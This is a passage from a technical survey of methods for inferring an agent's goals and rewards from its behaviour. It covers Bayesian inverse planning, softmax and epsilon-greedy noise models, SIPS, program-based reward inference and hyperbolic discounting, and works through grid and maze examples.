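Their method proposes words from what the player has already done. If the player puts *i* on top of *nk*, a simple statistical model of English spelling may suggest "pink". The method then uses a model of a player with limited planning to score how well each proposed word explains the moves, and keeps the better candidates. If the player next puts *t* on top of *p*, "pink" becomes improbable, because someone spelling it would not bury the *p*. The method proposes new words after every move and scores each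 one on the whole game so far, so late proposals can be compared fairly with early ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide each new candidate's score by the probability of proposing it, because a word that comes to mind easily is not necessarily a likely goal. A word that is ten times as likely to be proposed as another has ten times as many chances to join the shortlist, and the division cancels this advantage.

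In 16 games, the method's guesses had an overlap of between 0.33 and 0.36 with those of 100 people, depending on how many candidates it kept. An overlap of 1 would mean identical distributions of guesses. A full calculation over every word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the moves scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and all the methods scored well below 0.44, the overlap between one half of the participants and the other.

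The method matched people best when it kept only two candidates at a time. It then made some of the same mistakes as they did, such as continuing to favour a word that the first blocks had misleadingly suggested. It gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 with two candidates, compared with 0.18 with ten.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based the prior on how often each word occurs in English, but the raw frequencies fitted people's guesses poorly. A flatter prior fitted better, because people expect rarer words in a word game than in everyday language.

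### Goals and rewards written as programs

Many goals, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright, smallest first, involve conditions and an order of steps. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such goals as short Python programs. Given a scene, a program returns a task for a robot, which specifies what to achieve, in what order, and under which constraints.

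A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, proposes candidate programs from one to three demonstrations. A planning system then estimates how probable the demonstrations would be under each program, partly by comparing them with other ways of doing the same task. The vision-language model uses these estimates to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. On the 25 spatial tasks, the inferred program led to the right behaviour in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19% and 22%, so the extra demonstrations were of little use to the language model alone. When the tasks also involved conditions and counting, success after three demonstrations was 24% with the scores and 14% without.

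They also collected demonstrations of four long tasks with a real robot arm, and the method found the correct program for three of them. In new scenes, its planned behaviour achieved the demonstrator's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10%.

The scores also have to reward specific programs. A program that requires only a mug on a coaster fits every demonstration that a stricter program fits, and it is shorter. Suppose one in 50 ways of placing the mug keeps it upright throughout, and adding "keep it upright" takes 5 bits. One upright demonstration favours the stricter program by 50 to 1, while a description-length prior favours the shorter one by 32 to 1, so the stricter program ends up slightly ahead. After three upright demonstrations, it leads by about 3,900 to 1.

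Zandonati and colleagues make a prior that favours short programs optional, and rely mainly on the vision-language model to suggest sensible goals. Unlike the method for the word game, theirs does not correct for how likely the model is to propose each program. The final weights compare only the programs in the pool, and only approximate a posterior over all possible programs.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write whole reward functions in Python. It scores each function on how well it separates the states in an expert's trajectories from those in random ones. It then gives the language model examples that a function misclassified, has the model rewrite that function, and keeps the best functions for the next round.

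In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors, eight expert trajectories per task were enough to find reward functions that separated the test states perfectly. Sapora and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train an agent on many tasks at once. It succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. An older imitation method that used 2,000 trajectories per task reached 31%.

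This search returns one high-scoring function without probabilities, so it doesn't show how many other functions would have scored as well. A function with a perfect score can also be worse for training an agent than the true reward. On a task that involved opening a matching door, an agent trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward.

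### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the agent on the small grid is going to a fourth place, D, three squares south of the start. The observer still considers only A, B and C, with equal priors and β = 1. The agent takes three steps south.

None of the listed goals explains this behaviour, since every step is a mistake for all three. The posterior probabilities must still sum to one, and they come out at 0.24 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.15 for C. The observer favours B even though it lies due north, directly opposite to the agent's direction of travel. This is because an agent whose goal is due north has only one good move, so the softmax rule gives each particular mistake a higher probability under B than under A or C.

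More evidence makes things worse, since the probability of B reaches 98% if the agent keeps going south for ten steps. Assuming that the agent is more reliable does not help either. With β = 3, B already has a probability of 72% after three steps.

The problem is visible in the likelihoods but not in the posterior, which only compares the candidates with one another. Three steps south have an average probability of about 0.0005 under the listed goals, while an agent moving at random would take them with probability (1/4)³, or about 0.016.

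The observer can therefore add the random mover to the list as a "none of these" candidate. If it has a prior of 10%, and A, B and C have 30% each, its posterior after the three steps south is 78%. Adding it changes the result little when the list already includes the agent's goal. After the original walk of east, east and north, the random mover has a posterior of only 4%, and including it lowers the probability of C from 63% to 60%.

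A random mover is still a poor description of an agent that walks steadily south. The observer can instead give the 10% to goals outside the list, for instance four distant places to the north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. After the three steps south, these four goals have a combined probability of 91%. The observer's predictions also improve, with another step south given a 41% chance, compared with 21% using the random mover and 8% using only the original list.

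Baker and colleagues similarly let goals and subgoals lie at any square, marked or not, when people had to predict a new route. They also proposed a two-level model for cases where the observer is unsure whether something has goals. At the upper level, the observer compares intentional movement with the movement of inanimate objects and of living things that act without intention. At the lower level, the observer compares particular explanations of each kind of movement, such as individual goals for intentional movement.

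If "none of these" becomes probable, the observer can look for new candidates that fit the behaviour, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do after every move. On the grid, the observer would add places to the south and calculate their likelihoods from the first step.

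## Modelling an agent that chooses noisily

A decision model has to allow for mistakes. Under the strictest model, the agent always takes one of the best available actions, so a single mistake on the small grid is enough to make the model fail.

Suppose the agent wants A, at (3,0), and walks east, east, north, south, east. The step north is a slip, which adds two steps to its journey. An observer who rules out mistakes drops B after the first move, and after the second gives A a probability of 80% and C 20%. The step north lowers A to zero and leaves C with 100%. The step south is wrong for C, so C falls to zero as well, and the observer would have to divide zero by zero. The agent's arrival at A can't restore A's probability, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. With a longer list of candidates, the remaining goals would be ones that make the step north deliberate, such as visiting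 (2,1) on the way to A.

Economists have the same problem with purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents Afriat's theorem, which gives the exact condition for a series of purchases to fit some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good. For example, a shopper spends $10 a week on fruit. In the first week, apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and the shopper buys two apples and four bananas. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys four apples and two bananas. In either week, the other week's basket would have cost $8, leaving $2 for more fruit. Each basket would need a higher utility than the other, so no such utility function fits, even if the shopper is consistent in every other week. Krishnamurthy also covers statistical tests for noisy measurements of the agent's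 actions. Most work on inferring goals instead assumes that the agent's choices are noisy.

### Occasional random errors

*Agents and Devices* uses an ε-greedy model, in which the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. If n of the m available actions are best, the agent takes each best action with probability (1 − ε)/n and each of the others with probability ε/(m − n).

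The observer usually doesn't know ε, but can sum it out. Over T moves, of which G are good and B are bad, ε enters the likelihood only through the factor (1 − ε)^G ε^B. If every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the average of this factor is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^G ε^B dε = G! B! / (T + 1)!

The observer then multiplies by 1/n for each good move and by 1/(m − n) for each bad one. For the five-move walk to A, with equal priors over the goals, this gives:

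| Goal | Good moves | Bad moves | Integral | Other factors | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/180 | 0.76 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1/30 | 1/48 | 1/1440 | 0.10 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1/30 | 1/32 | 1/960 | 0.14 |

Goal A remains possible despite one mistake and ends up well ahead of the other two. The ranking depends only on the other factors, because the integral over ε is the same for all three goals. The walk contains four mistakes for B and only one for A, but a uniform prior on ε treats an agent that is wrong four times in five as just as plausible as one that is right four times in five.

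In a corridor with only two directions, those factors are all 1. Ten steps right in a row have a likelihood of 1/11 whether the agent's goal is at the right end or the left end, so the observer learns nothing about the goal. The problem is milder on a grid, because there are two or three ways to make each mistake.

The standard ε-greedy model avoids this. With probability ε, the agent chooses at random among all the actions, including the best ones, so even at ε = 1 it is only choosing at random. *Agents and Devices* uses a different version to get the simple integral. With the standard version and the same uniform prior on ε, ten steps to the right favour the right end by 2,047 to 1.

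### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Both versions of ε-greedy treat all errors alike, so stepping into a puddle is as probable as stepping off a cliff. The softmax rule from the grid example makes the probability of an error depend on how much the agent loses by it. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β [Q(a) − Q(b)]).

Suppose an agent can choose its best action, one with 1 less unit of utility, or one with 10 less. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes each of the two worse actions 5% of the time. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes the slightly worse action 27% of the time and the much worse one about once in 30,000 choices. If the observer sees the agent take the much worse action, this is far stronger evidence under the softmax model than under the ε-greedy model that the agent wants something else.

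This sensitivity to the size of a mistake can have odd effects. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at its goal and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. One step from the goal, a bad move's Q-value is 0.19 lower than a good move's. Twenty steps away, the gap is only 0.026, because the reward is discounted more heavily. With β = 10, a particular good move is 6.7 times as probable as a particular bad one at one step from the goal, but only 1.3 times as probable at twenty. Under this model, the agent therefore tends to wander at first and become more purposeful as it approaches, whereas under the ε-greedy model its error rate is the same throughout.

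As on the grid, adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. An observer may therefore be very unsure how high the Q-values in a state are and yet know quite well how much better one action is than another. Bajgar and colleagues account for this by letting the Q-values rise and fall together in their model of the uncertainty.

This property depends on dividing by the right sum. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood of a series of actions as

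(1/Z) exp(α Σᵢ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ)),

where α plays the role of β, and they treat Z as a constant when comparing reward functions. But the probabilities of the actions in each state have to add up to one, which requires dividing by Σ_a′ exp(α Q\*(sᵢ, a′)), and this sum changes with the reward function. Later work, such as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, normalises over the actions in each state.

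The difference can be large. For the first three moves of the walk, east, east and north, the Q-values add up to −8 if the goal is A, −16 if it is B and −15 if it is C. With β = 1 and a constant Z, the posterior probability of A is 99.9%. Normalising in each state gives A 36% and C 63%, as in the original calculation. A's probability is higher with a constant Z because A is close by, which makes all of its Q-values high, including those of moves the agent didn't take.

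It also favours reward functions that assign high rewards to every state. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by 10. This gives the agent no reason to act differently, but with α = 1 it multiplies the score by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for each observed action. Only the prior then keeps the inferred rewards from growing without limit.

### Strong desires or careful choices

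Even with the right normaliser, the scale of the rewards and β cannot be inferred separately under the softmax rule. Multiplying all the rewards by c multiplies every Q-value by c. If β is also divided by c, the product βQ stays the same, and so does the probability of every action.

On the grid, an agent that loses 1 per step and has β = 3 behaves exactly like one that loses 3 per step and has β = 1. The first cares less about wasted steps but chooses more carefully. An observer could not tell which of the two it was watching, however many steps the agent took.

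The observer therefore has to fix the scale by convention or through the prior. In the grid example, each step had a penalty of 1, and β then measured how strongly the agent tended to avoid wasted steps. A value of β from one study means little in another that measures rewards in different units.

### Choosing among whole trajectories

An observer can also apply the exponential rule to complete trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trajectory by features, such as the miles a driver covers on motorways, and look for a distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so assumes nothing beyond the match. When the agent's actions have predictable results, it has the form

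P(trajectory | θ) ∝ exp(U_θ(trajectory)),

where the utility is a weighted sum of the features. The scale of the weights does the work of β.

The maximum-entropy model and the step-by-step softmax can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes to the airport. The first junction offers a motorway or an old road, and the old road later divides in two. A softmax over Q-values at each junction gives the motorway a probability of one half and the other two routes a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third. The step-by-step model suits a driver who decides on the way, while the maximum-entropy model suits one who picks a whole route before leaving.

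On the small grid, 20 shortest routes lead to C. Four begin east, east, and three of those continue north. An agent that never wastes a step therefore begins east, east, north with probability 3/20 if it picks a whole route at random, and 1/8 if it picks at random between the good moves at each step.

Arbitrarily long routes are a more serious problem for the maximum-entropy model. On a grid without edges, each extra step multiplies the number of possible routes by about four and the weight of each route by e^(−β). With β = 1, the combined weight of all routes of a given length grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra step, so the total over all lengths is infinite. To keep the total finite, the observer has to assume a β above ln 4, or about 1.39, or limit the length of the routes.

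If the exponential rule covered chance events as well as the agent's choices, a golfer who wanted a hole in one would become more likely to get a helpful gust of wind. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by applying the randomness only to the agent's choices, given what has happened so far. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts this method to measure how far a goal can explain a system's behaviour.

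### Duplicate options

Exponential models also depend on how the observer counts the options. If a commuter likes the car and the bus equally, softmax gives each a probability of one half. If the bus company then paints half of its red buses blue and the observer lists red and blue buses separately, the predicted probability of taking the car falls to one third, although the commuter doesn't care about the colour.

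This is hard to avoid with trajectories, because any path has countless near-copies. Suppose a person can pass a table on the left or on the right, and the observer's list happens to contain ten similar paths on the left and one on the right. The observer thinks it equally likely that the person is indifferent or prefers the right by 2 units of utility. With β = 1, the model gives an indifferent person a 9% chance of going right, and someone who prefers the right a 42% chance. If the person goes right, the observer assigns a probability of 82% to a preference for the right. Treating left and right as two options would have given 64%.

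Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, repair this by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β U_θ(τ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′).

Here s(τ, τ′) measures the similarity of two trajectories, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for those with identical features. The sum includes the trajectory itself, so a path with no near-copies keeps its full weight. In the example, each path on the left is one of ten similar paths, so it gets a tenth of its former weight. An indifferent person is then equally likely to choose either side.

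The repair requires the observer to decide which differences between options matter before knowing what the agent wants. If the person chooses among the paths on the left by their distance from a hot stove, but the observer's features leave out the stove, the observer will merge paths that the person sees as distinct.

### Comparing the agent with random policies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule that doesn't use β. Under this rule, a utility function gains support if few randomly chosen policies would score as high on it as the agent's own policy does. The rule is part of PreDCA, a proposed design in which an AI infers its user's utility function and then acts on it. Kosoy later renamed the design Physicalist Superimitation.

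The rule rests on a measure of intelligence, g, from Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They state it in terms of losses, which an agent tries to keep low. In terms of utilities, it is

g(U) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(π) ≥ U(π\*)],

where π\* is the agent's policy, U(π) is the expected utility of a policy, and ξ is a distribution over policies that serves as the baseline. If one random policy in 1,000 does at least as well as the agent, g is about 10 bits. Combining this with the description-length prior, where K(U) is the length of U's description in bits, gives

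P(U | π\*) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(π) ≥ U(π\*)].

We can treat the agent's first three moves on the grid (east, east, north) as its whole policy and score a policy by how close it ends to the goal. Of the 64 possible three-move sequences, 16 end at least as close to A as the agent did, 49 at least as close to B, and 8 at least as close to C. With equal priors and a uniform baseline, the posterior is 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.60 for C. Softmax with β = 1 gave 0.36, 0.02 and 0.63.

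In effect, the rule fits a separate noise level to each candidate utility function. Suppose an agent picks at random from the best fraction q of policies, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of a wider research programme, calls quantilization. A policy π within that fraction has likelihood ξ(π)/q, which is highest when q is just large enough to include π. Kosoy's rule uses this best-fitting q for each utility function, whereas a Bayesian observer would average over q, as *Agents and Devices* averages over ε.

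Under a uniform baseline, a utility function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did and nothing else can easily outscore an ordinary goal. With four possible moves, this function gains 2 bits of support per move. If the agent alternates between east and north for 100 moves, the function gains 200 bits, but a short program can describe the pattern in perhaps 20. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. A random policy then has a reasonable chance of producing the same pattern, so the function gains little more than the number of bits needed to describe it.

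The rule is also harder to apply than softmax because it requires knowing the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arose. The observer usually has only a few trajectories.

### Inferring β along with the utilities

The observer on the grid could avoid choosing a value for β by averaging over two of them. In general, the observer gives β a prior and infers it together with the utility function:

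P(θ, β | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) P(β) Π_t P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β).

Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that α should be treated as unknown, but they fix it for simplicity. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer the corresponding parameter, β, by sampling it together with the reward function. Their prior on β is a Gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers. They report that they could determine an agent's preferences accurately even when its policy was suboptimal, and could then find policies that served those preferences better than the agent's own.

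The unknowns have to be inferred together because the evidence links them. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the joint posterior after east, east, north is:

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The two values of β remain almost equally probable overall, at 52% and 48%. But if the goal is A, the agent has wasted a move and is 95% likely to be the careless type. If the goal is C, it has made no mistakes and is 59% likely to be the careful type.

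Three moves provide little evidence about β, but an agent's reliability may stay the same from one episode to the next while its goals change, in which case the observer can combine evidence across episodes. A walk to C without a mistake (east, east, north, north, north, east) favours β = 3 over β = 1 by 2.6 to 1, and ten such walks favour it by about 14,000 to 1. This works only because the penalty for each step is fixed at 1. If the scale of the rewards were also unknown, the walks would provide evidence only about the product of β and that scale, and separate estimates of the two would depend on the priors.

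A wrong fixed β can mislead the observer in either direction. For the agent that slipped on its way to A, the probability of A comes out as follows:

| Assumed β | After east, east, north | After all five moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.94 |

With β = 0.1, the observer treats nearly everything as noise and is still unsure when the agent is standing on A. With β = 5, the observer nearly rules out A, the true goal, after one slip. A becomes probable again only because the step south would be a mistake under C, its main rival. Under a goal that included a stop at (2,1), neither step would be a mistake. The step north is about 7 times as probable under that goal as under A when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 5, so an observer who overestimates β will tend to interpret mistakes as deliberate.

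Inferring β does not help with mistakes that follow a pattern. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes irrational behaviour to some combination of limited computation or information, errors that vanish in the long run, and random noise. Softmax models only the random noise. If an agent takes the same wrong turn every morning because it never looks more than two steps ahead, the observer will infer a low β and predict random errors, even though the next mistake is easy to foresee.

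## Modelling an agent with limited planning or false beliefs

An agent can miss its goal by slipping while carrying out a good plan or by correctly following a poor one. Softmax allows for slips that are independent of one another, but a poor plan produces a series of consistent actions that lead somewhere other than the goal.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that wants a blue gem in a maze. Each key works only once, and the agent has one key and needs to collect two others before it can get to the gem. Instead, it uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and then cannot reach it. The agent fails because it did not plan far enough ahead, not because it made a mistake in carrying out its plan.

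An observer who uses softmax with a fixed penalty per step would conclude that this agent cannot want the blue gem. If the gem were its goal, opening that door would have a Q-value of minus infinity and a probability of zero, because no route leads to the gem once the key is gone. Suppose the observer instead assumes a reward of 1 at the gem and a discount factor of 0.9. A gem 20 steps away is then worth 0.12 and an unreachable one is worth 0, so with β = 1 opening the door is only 11% less probable than the best move. Neither model accounts for the fact that a short-sighted agent is likely to open this door because it wants the blue gem.

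### Why action noise misreads backtracking

Agents that plan badly often have to turn back. Suppose an agent with one key stands in a corridor. A door four steps to the right leads to a yellow gem, and a second door beyond the first leads to a blue gem. The agent therefore needs two keys to reach the blue gem, and the only other key is to the left. The agent walks four steps right, stops at the door, and walks four steps back.

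Under the softmax rule with β = 1, each step right is 7.4 times as probable if the agent wants the yellow gem as if it wants the blue one, and the reverse is true for each step left. The steps back therefore cancel the evidence from the outward steps.

Now suppose the observer assumes the agent plans before it acts. If the agent wants the blue gem, it has a 20% chance of overlooking the second key until it reaches the door. If it wants the yellow gem, it has a 1% chance of turning back at the door for some other reason.

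| Probability that the agent wants the blue gem | Softmax | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before it moves | 50% | 50% |
| After four steps right | 0.03% | 17% |
| After one step back | 0.2% | 95% |
| After four steps back | 50% | 95% |

Under the planning model, the turn is evidence of the agent's goal, because it shows that the agent has changed its plan and only one goal gives it a good reason to. Under softmax, the agent could walk back by making four separate mistakes, so the observer has to wait for enough steps to make that unlikely.

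### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a method around an agent of this kind and called it Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). The assumed agent behaves as follows:

1. It has a goal, which the observer models as a draw from the prior.
2. It draws a search budget at random, which is the largest number of states it will examine before acting. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. With the settings in the main experiments, the average is 38 states. The agent stops at 10 or fewer about 12% of the time and goes beyond 100 about 3% of the time.
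3. It searches for a plan with a noisy version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state it might examine next, A\* adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate, h, of the remaining cost to the goal. Ordinary A\* examines the state with the lowest total, f. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/ν), where ν sets the amount of noise.
4. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it selected. This is often a partial plan that stops short of the goal.
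5. It carries out the plan without slips. It searches again, with a new budget, only when the plan ends or something happens that the plan did not foresee.

The main experiments used ν = 0.1, which makes the agent about 22,000 times less likely to choose a state next if its total is 1 higher. The search therefore has almost no noise, and most bad plans come from small budgets and misleading estimates. In the maze, the estimate of the remaining distance ignores locked doors, so the square behind the nearest door looks promising. An agent that stops searching there will plan to use up its key.

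To infer the goal, the observer has to sum over the plans the agent might have had:

P(g | trajectory) ∝ P(g) Σ_plans Π_t P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ).

Here pₜ is the agent's plan at time t. There are too many possible plans to list, so SIPS uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis, or particle, pairs a goal with the plan the agent has made so far. The main experiments used ten particles per goal.

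When the agent moves, SIPS checks whether each hypothesised plan already gives an action for that step. If not, it runs one short search to extend the plan. It then lowers the weight of every hypothesis that predicted the wrong state. The comparison allows for small measurement errors, but a hypothesis that puts the agent one square away from its observed position still has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000.

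When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS copies those and drops the rest. This can eliminate the true goal too early, especially if the agent starts with a poor plan. To counter this, an optional rejuvenation step proposes goals near the agent's current state and new plans that branch off where an old hypothesis went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step for trajectories with long detours or failures, but found it hard to tune and left it out of the main accuracy tests.

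### Accuracy and running time

The tests covered four domains. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. Doors, Keys and Gems is the maze game. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, the agent attacks up to ten servers for one of 20 purposes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two softmax-based versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The ordinary version estimates Q-values for every goal in advance by updating randomly chosen states. The "oracle" version is given the states that the test trajectories will visit and updates only those, which would be impossible in practice. Each cell shows how often the true goal ranked first halfway through the trajectory, followed by the average computing time per step.

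| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7 s |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The ordinary version did no better than chance in the maze and the intrusion domain, because even 250,000 updates reached too few of the relevant states. SIPS examined about 2,100 states in the maze. The methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, which could explain small differences in time but not the gap between 0.9 and 154 seconds.

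SIPS has a smaller advantage where solving the whole problem is feasible. Three quarters of the way through the Taxi trajectories, ordinary Bayesian IRL ranked the true goal first 92% of the time, compared with 67% for SIPS. By that point, the oracle version of Bayesian IRL also did better than SIPS in all four domains. The suboptimal test trajectories also came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings.

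Further tests addressed this last problem by changing the agent. In the maze, SIPS was right 73% of the time at the three-quarter mark when its assumptions matched the agent. This fell to 53% for an agent that gave up searching much sooner, and to 58% for an agent with softmax noise. It rose to 80% for an optimal agent and 90% for one with a better estimate of distances, since the goals of agents that plan well are easier to infer. On trajectories from five human players, SIPS scored 79% in the maze and 73% in Block Words, where it had scored 87% when the planner matched. People evidently don't plan exactly as SIPS assumes, but their behaviour was close enough for SIPS to be useful.

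### Comparison with human judgements

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge an agent's goal at regular points in ten maze trajectories, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of oracle Bayesian IRL. In one trajectory, the agent seemed to be heading for the yellow gem but then went back for a second key. The people and SIPS quickly switched to judging the blue gem to be the goal, while Bayesian IRL still gave yellow a high probability. This pilot study had too few participants to establish the exact size of the difference, but the difference is in the direction the corridor example would suggest.

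The methods also differed on the failed plan with the wasted key. SIPS identified the blue gem as the goal when the agent turned towards the door, and its inference stayed the same after the key was gone. Bayesian IRL gave a red gem the highest probability throughout. A third method, plan recognition as planning, gives a goal a lower probability the longer the agent's route is compared with the best route to that goal. It was very accurate on optimal trajectories, although it took up to 30 times as long as SIPS. But when the agent got stuck, this method returned to giving all three gems the same probability, because it assumes that every goal remains reachable.

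### Planners that can also slip

SIPS attributes all mistakes to planning, but the agent in the word game studied by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2024 can make mistakes both in planning and in choosing a move. Before each move, it uses a fixed amount of search to improve its Q-value estimates a little, then chooses by softmax over them. The computation needed for inference grows in proportion to the number of goals, the number of search steps per move and the number of moves. With 800 candidate words, 100 search steps per move and 20 moves, the observer has to simulate up to 1.6 million search steps. That is feasible, but the number of goals can grow very quickly.

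Zandonati and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake with two rationality parameters, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out. An observer can then describe someone who had a sensible idea and an unsteady hand, or the reverse. They judge a strategy by how well it tends to go, using the quantity

F = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β · cost)],

where the average runs over many simulated attempts, failed attempts count as zero, and β is the parameter for carrying out the strategy. Suppose one strategy works once in 100 attempts at a cost of 1, and another always works at a cost of 3. With β = 1, F is 5.6 for the risky strategy and 3.0 for the safe one. If the other parameter is also 1, the demonstrator is about 13 times as likely to choose the safe strategy, even though the risky one has the cheaper best case.

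This model can handle a robot arm's continuous movements only approximately, and it needs graphics processors to simulate enough attempts at each strategy.

### Inferring how far an agent looks ahead

SIPS fixes the distribution of search budgets in advance, but an observer can instead infer it, since some agents think further ahead than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out but stays the same length, the agent goes to the blue star. Softmax cannot explain the change, because the true values of the two routes are the same as before, but an agent that looks only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

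If b is the budget, the observer sums it out:

P(a | s, R) = Σ_b P(b) P(a | s, R, b).

Running a separate planner for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can be stopped at any moment. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so a single run gives the action probabilities for all 20 budgets.

The first test used simulated agents that searched a maze to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A softmax model predicted 20%, and its inferred rationality parameter was about the same for all five agents. These agents followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows mainly that the method can recover the budget when those assumptions hold.

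The gain in accuracy was much smaller with people. The method predicted 44.2% of about 75,000 moves from human chess games when it fitted a separate budget distribution for each level of player, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that adjusts a different search parameter. In a game where a speaker describes a colour to a listener, the budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. The method was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a softmax model when it grouped players by skill, and 0.8 points less accurate when it grouped rounds of the game by difficulty.

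The inferred budgets were more informative than the predictions. Stronger chess players had larger budgets, and budgets also rose against stronger opponents and in slower games. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while better players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. The chess study assumed that all the players were trying to win, so it did not have to infer their goals.

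### Temptation and inconsistent choices

More computation would not fix every systematic error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats smoking as this person's preference may predict their behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

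They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

How this change affects a walk through town depends on whether the agent foresees it. Suppose a donut is worth 5, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and k = 1. The donut shop is four steps away. The short route to the café takes six steps and passes the shop, while a longer route takes eight and avoids it. At the start, the discounted value of the donut is 5/5 = 1, and that of the café by the short route is 10/7, or about 1.4. A "Naive" agent therefore sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 5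 and the café only 10/3, so the agent goes in. A "Sophisticated" agent foresees this, so it takes the longer route, which is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, and gets to the café.

The observer does not know the agent's type in advance, so Evans and colleagues compute a joint posterior over the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its type, the value of k and the amount of softmax noise. They give each a uniform prior within a fixed range.

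In one of their examples, the agent eats at the donut shop in two out of three episodes and takes a detour to the café in the other. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. Their model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The detour is hard to explain unless the agent was avoiding the donut shop, and if it was, one would expect it to eat donuts when it could not avoid the temptation. The probability rises further if the observer assigns a lower prior probability to a high level of noise.

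Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. People therefore did not simply count choices, although they were almost evenly split. The agent was imaginary, so the experiment compares the model with human judgement but does not measure how often either would be right about a real person. In the model, a preference is what the agent would choose without discounting. By using this definition, the observer decides which of the agent's conflicting choices to count, and behaviour alone may not be able to justify that decision.

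### Inferring beliefs along with goals

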